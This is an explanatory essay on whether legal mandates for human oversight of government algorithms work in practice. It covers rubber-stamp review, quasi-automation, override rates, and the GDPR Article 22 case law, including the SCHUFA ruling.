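# Human oversight mandates and the legitimation of flawed automated decisions

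## What is a human oversight mandate, and what is it meant to do?

A human oversight mandate is a legal or official requirement that a person review, approve or be able to overrule an algorithm's output in individual cases. Governments have put these mandates in data protection laws, administrative directives and rules on particular technologies. They usually allow an agency to use an algorithm to help decide who receives a benefit, who stays in jail before trial or which family a social worker visits, provided that a person keeps some control over the outcome.

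Child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a typical case. When someone reports a concern about a child, staff at the county's Department of Human Services must decide whether to investigate. Along with the allegation, they see a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years because of abuse or neglect. If the score is high but the allegation sounds minor, the worker can follow the score and send an investigator, or judge that the model has missed something and decide not to investigate. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) quotes the county's assurance that supervisors have "full discretion" over these decisions and that the tool does not dictate them.

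A risk score expresses how likely a bad outcome is for a person or case. The worker who checks the score is the reviewer, and a decision to depart from the algorithm's recommendation is an override. A false positive is a high score for a family in which the bad outcome would never have happened, and it can lead to a needless investigation. A false negative is a low score for a child who turns out to need protection. The Allegheny model forecasts whether officials will remove a child from the home, so it could predict removals well and still misjudge danger. Reducing false negatives usually increases false positives. For example, *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes software that looks for cancer in photographs of skin. If its makers tune it to catch more cancers, it will usually raise more false alarms over harmless spots.

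In a yes-or-no decision, an override corrects a mistake if the algorithm was wrong and creates one if the algorithm was right. For example, a tool might err in 100 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer might override it 60 times. If 40 of those overrides correct errors, the agency ends up with 80 wrong decisions. If only 20 do, it ends up with 120, more than the 100 it would have made without a reviewer. The reviewer overrides the tool equally often in both cases, so a high override rate doesn't prove that review works.

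Reviewers can rely on an automated system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong recommendation, or miss a problem it failed to flag, despite evidence of the error. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment.

### How algorithms enter public decisions

In the settings that cause the most public argument, algorithms seldom decide alone. Judges see risk scores before they set bail or pass sentence, and police officers receive possible matches from facial recognition software. The Austrian employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers, and calls the algorithm's output a "second opinion". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a system as automated decision-making if it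 makes or supports a decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision.

Agencies adopt these tools to save money and because they expect more accurate and consistent decisions than officials make unaided. Green raises two concerns. Many of the tools have had high error rates or have treated women, minorities and poor people worse. Algorithms also apply fixed rules, whereas people expect a court or a welfare office to respond to their particular situation. Oversight mandates seem to combine the algorithm's consistency with human judgment for cases where consistency would produce a bad result. Green thinks this approach is confused from the start, because it requires both rule-following and discretion without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.

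These mandates are usually described with the phrase "human in the loop", which writers use loosely. Crootof and colleagues apply it to any individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a narrower definition, in which a person is in the loop only if they must act before a decision takes effect. If the decision would go ahead anyway and the person can only stop or change it, the person is "on the loop". The narrower definition is more useful because it distinguishes systems that may look much alike to the person at the screen. When a reviewer is distracted, a system that waits for approval halts, while one that allows thirty seconds for a veto goes ahead with the decision. But the definition covers only the person's causal role, so a clerk who approves every case unread is still in the loop.

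Oversight can also mean more than checking single outputs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Oversight in this sense includes a radiologist correcting one faulty scan report, a developer watching for declining accuracy over many scans and retraining the model, and a compliance officer using patients' reports to force that retraining. Most mandates concern work like the radiologist's, which deals with one case at a time.

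### Three approaches in 41 policy documents

In the best-known survey of such mandates, Green gathered 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms, and sorted them by the principle each one stressed. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

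| Approach | Proposed or passed laws | Policy guidance | Documents on US risk assessments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Stress human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Demand "meaningful" input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 23 | 8 | 10 | 41 |

The totals cover only the documents Green collected, not all the world's laws. He sought out documents on two controversial American uses of risk scores, in criminal justice and in Allegheny County's child welfare service, and all ten he found fall under discretion. Many come from people with an interest in defending a tool. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS score used in American courts, wrote that staff should use their professional judgment and override the computed risk where appropriate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing on the understanding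 that judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the model for laws against solely automated decisions, restricts significant decisions about a person that involve no human. Kenya, Argentina, Mauritius and South Africa have similar default prohibitions. Brazil's law allows such decisions but gives protections to the people they affect. One common protection, included in twelve of Green's documents, is the right to ask for a human to review the decision afterwards. That right puts the burden on the person the decision has already hurt, who may not know they have it.

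Canada's rules for its federal departments illustrate the emphasis on discretion. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to first rate how much a system could affect people, on a scale from I to IV. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse, the process must include specific points of human intervention and a human must make the final decision. These levels also impose duties that don't involve reviewing individual cases, such as outside peer review and, at level IV, the Treasury Board's approval before the system may run.

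The 2023 wording left open what the human was supposed to check. The Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that at the higher levels humans review outputs for "accuracy and appropriateness", and that departments record overrides and use the records to find and fix problems. Ottawa amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes in general terms, as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring. The proposal to record overrides matters because a department cannot do the arithmetic above without a record of when reviewers departed from the algorithm and how those cases turned out.

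Washington State's facial recognition law is among those that require "meaningful" human input. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.030 Meaningful human review* (2020) requires state and local agencies that use facial recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as denying someone housing, insurance, a job or health care, to ensure that those decisions are subject to meaningful human review. A companion provision, *RCW 43.386.010 Definitions*, describes meaningful human review as review by one or more people who have had the training that the law prescribes and who have authority to alter the decision. Green's complaint that no policy in his survey defines "meaningful" is therefore not quite right here.

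But this definition only covers who the reviewer is and what the reviewer may do, not how long a review should take, what evidence the reviewer must look at or how many errors a review ought to catch. Quartz explained in *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* that agencies may therefore use facial recognition to deny people loans, housing or education, so long as a trained person has the power to overturn the machine's decision. Green's broader objection therefore still holds despite the correction. The documents he examines tend to agree that a meaningful reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information as well, but they offer no standard for telling whether a reviewer is doing so.

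### What the reviewer is there to do

Legislators rarely explain what they want from the human. Crootof and colleagues argue that without a stated purpose nobody can tell whether adding a person has achieved anything, and they list nine possible roles:

- correcting the system's errors, its poor fit to particular situations, or its biases
- resilience, meaning a person who can take over in a breakdown or shut the system off
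- justification, by giving reasons for the decision
- protecting the dignity of the people affected
- accountability, so that there is someone to hold liable or to censure
- standing in for other people and their values, or serving as proof that somebody did something
- friction, which slows automated decisions down
- preserving human jobs (the "warm body" role)
- acting as the interface between the system and its users

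Four purposes do most of the work in arguments for oversight mandates.

The most obvious purpose of a human oversight mandate is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and then began to seize wages and tax refunds from those who did not answer. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found that 93 percent of the fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not precisely measure the effect of review. It does suggest that review reduced errors, though many remained.

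Fitting a decision to individual circumstances is a different job, because the algorithm may have worked as designed. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The assumption holds for most patients, but a doctor who knows that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can adjust for that. However, the more often officials tailor results to individuals, the less an agency can promise to treat like cases alike.

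Respect for dignity does not depend on accuracy in the same way. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and some philosophers hold that treating an individual justly requires a human judgment about that person. Someone who believes this will want a person involved even if the algorithm is right more often.

The remaining purpose is to keep someone answerable. A claimant who loses a benefit needs an official who can give reasons and whom a court or a superior can hold to account. Naming a reviewer provides such an official, but it is less clear that the reviewer is the right person to hold accountable, since a caseworker did not choose the software and usually cannot change it.

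A mandate can fail at one of these purposes and succeed at another. An official who listens to a claimant and explains the decision may satisfy the demand for respect without ever catching an error. A technician who corrects wrong outputs without meeting the claimant improves accuracy, but gives the claimant no hearing and no named person to hold responsible. Crootof and colleagues add that a regulator may reasonably accept somewhat worse performance to keep a human present for the sake of another value. So evidence that reviewers miss errors counts heavily against a mandate that promises accuracy, but much less against one that promises a hearing.

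### The critique in brief

Most governments promise that human oversight will ensure accuracy, or at least protect against the algorithm's mistakes. Critics argue that reviewers cannot reliably do the job the rules give them, and that their presence leads officials, courts and the public to accept an algorithm they would otherwise have fixed or refused.

The evidence on whether human oversight works is mixed. Green reads the "vast majority" of research as showing that people cannot perform the oversight that policies call for, yet he also cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the screening tool's errors. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control, and try to specify how to organise it better. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) side with Green in *Humanwashing* and summarise a review by Vaccaro and colleagues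 of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. A pair can fall short of that standard and still do better than the person working alone. Combining them tended to help when the AI was no better than the human and to hurt when the AI was better. If that pattern holds in government offices, human review adds least where an agency had the best reason to adopt the algorithm.

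## When an official stays in the process, who actually decides?

Officials were making policy case by case long before their offices used software. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and judges. He called them street-level bureaucrats. Legislators and senior managers set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but those rules leave many decisions to these employees. A police officer chooses whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook. A prison guard who reports an inmate for "silent insolence" has to decide what counts as a dirty look. Lipsky argued that such choices, added together, become the agency's policy.

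He did not claim that these workers used their freedom well. Their caseloads are too large for individual attention, so they develop routines for handling people in bulk. At best the routines are fair, and at worst they rest on favouritism and stereotypes. He still thought society was not ready to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". His account is a useful baseline because it shows that an official can process claimants mechanically without any algorithm.

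### How discretion moved to the designers

Two decades later, some large agencies had left such decisions to machines. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced the change in the Netherlands and divided it into three stages.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What computers do | Store data and support staff | Assess cases and organise the work | Carry out and control the whole process |
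| Human involvement in single cases | Full | Partial | None in routine cases |
| Legal rules | Open | Detailed | Detailed |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Where discretion lies | With the caseworker | Partly with the caseworker, increasingly in the software | With designers, legal policy staff and IT experts |

Student grants went through all three. Originally, officials in the grants department knew many of the students and decided who was gifted and poor enough to deserve money. They could give women less than men because they assumed women could sew their own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

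Staff began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But each automated step forced them to standardise the step before it. Printed templates needed fixed categories of decision, which in turn needed a fixed list of facts. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. Officially they still assessed the applications, but in practice, as Bovens and Zouridis put it, they "merely pressed a button". A 1986 law then specified the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and a person considered the case only if the student objected. After another reorganisation, around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear as well.

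Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter, and several people could take the circumstances into account. The police officer might give a warning, the prosecutor might reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge might hear drivers who refused to pay. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences into administrative law and built a computer system to go with the new law. Cameras photographed the number plate, and a central collection agency sent out a fixed fine without anyone examining the case. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might once have persuaded the prosecutor to lower the fine, but the new law didn't allow this. Drivers could still appeal to the prosecutor, though few did.

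Bovens and Zouridis saw gains in this, because software calculates a grant without considering whether the applicant came by car. But they worried that the power to interpret the law had moved to system designers, whom nobody was checking. Designers have to turn vague statutory terms into definitions and decision trees, and each choice then applies to every applicant. The designers of the student finance system, for example, built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. Over the twentieth century, courts, superiors and objection procedures had come to restrain officials who decide single cases. There were no comparable checks on designers, whose work Bovens and Zouridis considered closer to legislation.

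They also feared a new kind of arbitrariness, in which an agency treats people unjustly by ignoring what is unusual about them. Their remedies included parliamentary review of how rules become software, public access to the decision trees, and hardship clauses that let citizens raise facts for which the program has no field.

In a footnote, Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that decisions were legally sounder when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors arose where the system covered a case only in part, because officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis inferred that the screen-level bureaucracy might be the worst of the three arrangements. It is also the one that most resembles what an oversight mandate prescribes, in which software proposes a decision and an official accepts or rejects it. A single piece of research is limited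 evidence, but the finding suggests that keeping an official in the process does not automatically combine the strengths of the official and the software.

### Where officials still have a say

In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) revised their theory and reported that computers made 77 percent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled some 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. Tax officials handle the remaining returns, roughly 1.1 million, but software selects them by setting aside those that match certain fraud-risk rules. So even where an official has real discretion, a program has often already chosen which cases the official will see and marked them as suspicious.

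Designers now share their influence with data analysts and software developers. Data analysts search tax records for patterns and suggest which returns to examine more closely. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building and proposes changes to the software. Managers must approve the proposals, so the developers have no formal power, but Zouridis and colleagues found that these developers steer much of the software's development.

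Agencies have meanwhile connected their systems in chains. A tax assessment also sets a person's official income in a national database, and other agencies use that figure for means-tested benefits. Some systems could not delete a decision that an agency had withdrawn and could only attach a note that it was inaccurate. An official who reviews a refused benefit at the end of such a chain may apply the rules perfectly to a wrong income figure and have no power to change it.

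The main criticism of the theory is that discretion in the front office never went away. Jorna and Wagenaar, whose 2007 study Zouridis and colleagues discuss, found that operational staff in highly automated agencies still had room to interpret and choose, and they argued that the technology had concealed this discretion. Managers who once talked to caseworkers now read system reports that don't show the judgments behind an entry. Staff who know how the software works can also describe a case in the way that produces the outcome they want. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), on Canada's system for sorting visa applications, similarly treats algorithms as shifting discretion between people and stages of the process. The legal scholar McCann argues that an algorithm cannot have discretion but can restrict the discretion that legislators and the public expect officials to use.

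These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If software settles a tax return entirely, no caseworker is left to exercise discretion, and the original theory holds. The critics' argument is strongest for cases that people still handle. Bovens and Zouridis also limited their claim to agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed if-then rules, and made no prediction about teaching, nursing or policing. A child welfare worker in Allegheny County who weighs a risk score against an allegation is outside the theory's main scope. To find out who decides in cases like this, researchers have to look at how the workers do their jobs.

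### Quasi-automation

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls a system quasi-automated if it is in effect automatic but includes a person who only rubber-stamps its output, as Dutch grants officials did by pressing buttons in the early 1980s. Legal limits on fully automated decisions may not apply once a person takes part, which gives organisations a reason to add one. He offers three cases.

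The first is the driver of a partly automated car. In studies that Wagner cites, drivers needed around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Few emergencies allow that much time. He concludes that the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable after an accident. The case is a slightly awkward example of rubber-stamping, since the car doesn't wait for the driver's approval. In Baum and Laux's terms, the driver is "on the loop".

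Border searches fit better. Police use algorithms to analyse passenger name records, the data that travellers give when they book a flight, sometimes together with social media data bought from private companies. The algorithms estimate the probability that a passenger belongs to some group of criminals, such as drug smugglers, and police set the threshold for a search. An officer may in theory ignore the result, but Wagner thinks this very unlikely, partly because of conversations with people who know these systems. Police also use the searches to test the algorithm. A search that finds nothing is as informative for this as one that finds drugs, so an officer who let flagged passengers through would undermine the test.

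The third case is outsourced content moderation at Facebook in the 2010s. Algorithms and counts of user complaints determined which posts reached a moderator. Moderators had a few seconds for each post, and another algorithm checked their answers for consistency. Wagner accepts that the company may have needed people for work that software could not yet do, but he suspects that it also wanted to give the impression of human control. His suspicion is plausible, but it is unproven because much of his evidence here comes from press reports and anecdotes.

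### Seven criteria and a border guard

Wagner proposes seven criteria for identifying quasi-automation. He doesn't say how to measure them, so the last two columns of the table give examples of what an agency could count and what it would still have to judge.

| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation | Measurable | Matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Little time for the task | Seconds per case, length of the queue | How long a competent review takes |
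| Qualification | Poor preparation for this specific task | Training hours, test results | Which skills the task requires |
| Liability | Heavy legal liability if something fails | Legal rules, past claims | Whether liability exceeds real control |
| Support | Little psychological or other help | Breaks, staffing, access to counselling | Whether people can sustain the work |
| Adaptation | The person must adapt to the system | Changes that staff request and obtain | Whether the system serves its operator |
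| Access to information | Relevant information is missing | Data on the screen, files opened | Which information is relevant |
| Agency | No authority to change the result, or very rare use of it | Formal powers, override rate | Whether the person feels free to disagree |

The border guard shows how the criteria work in practice. Wagner quotes a publication on Frontex, the EU's border agency, according to which a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He infers that guards would hardly have much longer to assess an algorithm's result. This is reasonable, but the figure describes ordinary border checks and does not show how much time guards spend on the few passengers the algorithm flags.

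A guard who sees 300 travellers an hour has 12 seconds for each. Twelve seconds might be enough to compare a face with a photograph, but it isn't enough to work out why a model has connected someone's booking with smuggling. The time criterion therefore points firmly towards quasi-automation.

Qualification is harder to assess, because Wagner gives no details of the training. A guard may be good at spotting forged passports but not know how to interpret a statistical prediction. Wagner is more definite about liability. People implementing the passenger-record rules in several EU countries told him that officers are personally liable for mistakes, while no liability framework covers the software's developers.

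The support criterion suits content moderators, who look at disturbing images all day, better than it suits guards. For a guard, support would mean relief from hours of concentration, and the duty roster would largely show whether guards get it. Adaptation is a mixed case. Some officers who run these systems can add a variable, such as whether the passenger paid for the ticket in cash, and see whether the searches then catch more smugglers, which gives the police influence over future flags. But the guard facing a flagged passenger today still has to carry out the search, and so adapts to the system.

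The guard has one source of information that the algorithm lacks, the traveller standing at the desk. To disagree sensibly, the guard would also need the booking data and the reason for the flag, and nobody can read all of that in 12 seconds, even if the screen shows it. As for agency, the guard is formally free to disagree, but if Wagner's informants are right, hardly anyone uses that freedom.

So time, liability, adaptation and agency point towards quasi-automation, while qualification, support and information remain unknown. Wagner sets no weights or cut-offs, so these results can't be read as a score of four out of seven. Time probably deserves the most weight in this example, since neither training nor better information can do much good in 12 seconds. Liability deserves less, because it is a warning sign only where it exceeds the person's control. A surgeon carries heavy liability and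 plainly makes decisions, and Wagner himself thinks that people with more control should accept more liability.

### What a low override rate can show

Reviewers' agency looks like the easiest criterion to check, because a public body can count how often they override the algorithm. Wagner expects reviewers with real authority to use it regularly, and thinks it highly likely that those who very rarely disagree with the algorithm have too little agency. But reviewers may also agree with the algorithm because it is right.

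Suppose an algorithm gets 10 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A perfect reviewer would override it ten times, a rate of 1 percent. If the algorithm gets 200 wrong, a reviewer with the same 1 percent rate misses at least 190 of them. The override rate is therefore informative only when compared with the algorithm's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about people who review AI systems' work on software, proposes this comparison and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its decisions.

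A reviewer who approves every decision in a small sample is not necessarily a rubber stamp. If an algorithm errs independently in 1 percent of cases, a batch of 50 has about a 60 percent chance of containing no errors (0.99 to the power of 50 is about 0.6), so a reviewer who approves the entire batch may have done everything right. With 500 cases, the chance of no errors falls below 1 percent, and approving all of them is strong evidence of a rubber stamp.

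A matching rate also doesn't show that the reviewer overrode the right cases, so someone has to examine the cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting known faults and measuring how many the reviewer catches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the reviewer's agreements and requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. The second approach is useful because most records explain only the overrides, so they don't reveal whether the reviewer approved the other cases without properly checking them.

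At the border, even the error rate is hard to measure. If a search of a flagged passenger has a one-in-ten chance of finding drugs, nine in ten searches will find nothing even though the algorithm's probabilities are correct. A guard who searches everyone flagged might be rubber-stamping the algorithm's decisions, or might agree with the police force that a one-in-ten chance justifies a search. Guards improve on the algorithm only if they can tell, better than chance, which flagged passengers are innocent. The police won't learn how many smugglers the algorithm missed unless they also search some passengers it did not flag.

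A single override rate can also average over very different kinds of review. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, reports that employers considered their recruitment process to have meaningful human involvement because hiring managers looked at automated scores and selected candidates by hand. However, the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. The same manager could therefore be choosing among the highest-scoring applicants while rubber-stamping the rejection of the rest, in which case quasi-automation mostly affects the candidates the software rated worst.

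### Being in the loop and appearing to be

A rejected candidate can't see any of this from outside, and may well assume that somebody read the application. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish whether a person is in the loop from whether one appears to be. They count someone as in the loop only if they have meaningful influence over particular cases. This is stricter than Baum and Laux's purely causal definition. It also excludes programmers, so the designers who hold most of the discretion in a system-level bureaucracy are not in the loop.

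| | A person is in the loop | No person is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be** | Manifest humanity: a traditional court hearing | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk who cannot depart from the rules |
| **No person appears to be** | Faux automation: a "robot" that a remote worker steers | Full automation: an openly automatic process |

Designers call a feature skeuomorphic if it imitates an older object without needing to, like the shutter click of a phone camera. The paper's example is the clerk in the table. A driver goes to the motor vehicle office to register a car and learns that the insurance card must be on paper. The clerk looks like someone a good argument could persuade, but usually has no authority to make an exception, so the human presence is ornamental.

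Brennan-Marquez and colleagues regard this as the same phenomenon as quasi-automation, but they focus on what the affected person can see, while Wagner focuses mainly on the reviewer's working conditions. The difference matters in practice. If an agency put up a sign saying that the clerk cannot change any decision, it would correct the false appearance, but the decisions would be as automatic as before.

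A system can also look automated when people are doing much of the work. Google presented its Duplex assistant as software that books appointments by phone, then told the *New York Times* that a human had started about a quarter of the calls and had stepped into about 15 percent of those that began automatically. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also classify content moderation as faux automation, because users blame an algorithm for judgments made largely by human reviewers. Wagner, however, uses content moderators as an example of people who barely decide anything. Both may be right about some of the work, since spotting an obviously banned image takes less interpretation than judging a joke. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues concede that their matrix is a simplification and that influence comes in degrees.

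On their account, a false appearance of human involvement does harm in two ways. It leads people to spend their effort on an official who can't help them, and it deprives the public of a chance to debate whether a particular kind of decision should be automated. The Dutch agencies support the second point. Bovens and Zouridis observed that ministers and members of parliament approved the new rules and paid for the computers but never explicitly debated whether officials should stop deciding.

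## What do laws against solely automated decisions protect?

European data protection law restricts some of the automation that Bovens and Zouridis described. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article covers companies as well as public bodies. Its protection depends heavily on the meaning of "solely", which the regulation doesn't define.

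### How Article 22 works

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) is the final authority on what the GDPR means. Its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, sets out three conditions that must all hold for Article 22 to apply.

The GDPR's rule applies only to decisions, a term it doesn't define but which the CJEU reads broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The decision must be based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate people or predict their behaviour). It must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is an example from the GDPR's preamble. A film recommendation normally wouldn't have such an effect.

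Although Article 22 speaks of a "right", the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle. An organisation that takes such a decision unlawfully breaks the rule even if the person affected never complains. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

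An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, but the CJEU held that those safeguards must include the same three rights. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

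### What an organisation gains by adding a reviewer

Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 loan applications a month. If no person takes part, the lender needs one of the three exceptions, must explain the logic and must provide a human to any applicant who asks for one. Now suppose the lender pays a clerk to confirm each refusal, which takes ten seconds per application, or less than three hours a month. If the clerk's click counts as human involvement, Article 22 and those duties no longer apply. The lender must still follow the GDPR's general rules on lawful and fair processing, but the applicant is worse off than under open automation, because nobody has considered the application and the applicant can no longer insist that somebody does.

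Green calls human oversight policies a "regulatory loophole" for this sort of reason, and the clerk is a clear example of what Wagner calls quasi-automation. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, but the clerk would pass their purely causal test for being in the loop.

The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, warned in guidelines revised in February 2018 that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely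 automated.

The lender's clerk plainly fails this test. But guidelines don't bind courts, and applicants can't see most of the relevant facts, which are inside the organisation. A dispute between Uber and several of its drivers shows how much depends on what proof a court demands. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and maintained that its risk team had reviewed the cases. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber had not shown that its staff had any real influence on the outcome, and described their part as not much more than a purely symbolic act. Both courts considered the same procedure, so a nominal human review may satisfy one judge but not another.

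### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

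If the CJEU had accepted that argument, she would have had no one to get an explanation from. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had made no decision, while the bank, which did make the decision, would generally not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work in this way. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

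Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law forum, notes that nobody disputed that the scores were produced automatically. The difficult question was whether a score counts as a decision. The CJEU held that it does, which placed the decision at an earlier stage where no employee was involved. The court therefore never had to settle how much a bank employee must do for a decision to stop being "solely" automated.

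Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment a little more broadly, as covering lenders whose staff take part in decisions but follow the score almost every time. That fairly describes the practical effect. Strictly, though, the CJEU held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself the automated decision, and it didn't find that the bank's staff merely approved whatever the score indicated.

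The judgment makes a token reviewer at the bank less useful, but the CJEU didn't define "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 percent of low scorers probably meets the standard, while one that refuses 70 percent might not. Even the higher figure doesn't prove that staff defer to the score, since they might have refused most of the same people on other grounds. The CJEU also stressed that three parties were involved. That part of its argument is weaker where one agency both calculates the score and makes the final decision, because the agency can't claim not to know its own method.

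SCHUFA itself now needed one of the exceptions. The obvious basis for one was a German statute on credit scoring, but the referring court had serious doubts about the statute because it regulates the use of scores, not their calculation. The CJEU sent the case back and instructed the court that any such national law must also meet the GDPR's other requirements.

### Rulings after SCHUFA

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court extended the reasoning to a single public body two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. The case concerned the employment service's algorithm for estimating job seekers' prospects, whose output the service calls a "second opinion". The court set aside a lower court's judgment that had allowed the system because advisers took the final decision on support. Under SCHUFA, the estimate could itself be an automated decision if the advisers relied on it heavily, so the lower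 court had to examine how they used it. This ruling may matter more than SCHUFA for oversight mandates, since most public bodies that use risk scores have their own staff take the final decision.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on the right to an explanation in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling helps people challenge automated decisions, because it is hard to contest a score without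 knowing what went into it.

### Reform in Britain and the EU

Britain kept the GDPR in its domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so the Working Party's objection to token gestures has become part of the statute, at least in outline. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling.

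The Act also narrowed the general restriction, which now mainly covers decisions that use sensitive data. An organisation may fully automate most other decisions as long as it informs people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could lower the standard without a new Act.

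The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection sets out the test in more detail than the statute does. Under the guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider all the input data and take additional factors into account. By that standard, the low-scoring job applicants whom hiring managers never looked at may well have received solely automated decisions, since each person's rejection is a separate decision.

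The EU's reform is less advanced. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 on 19 November 2025, in a package that the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* summarises. The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under specific conditions. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The conditions would have stayed much the same, but the change in wording matters because the CJEU's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition rests partly on the existing wording.

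National governments resisted the change of structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early text from the Council, where the member states negotiate, that appeared to drop it. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) described a compromise that keeps the prohibition, its limited exemptions and its status as a right.

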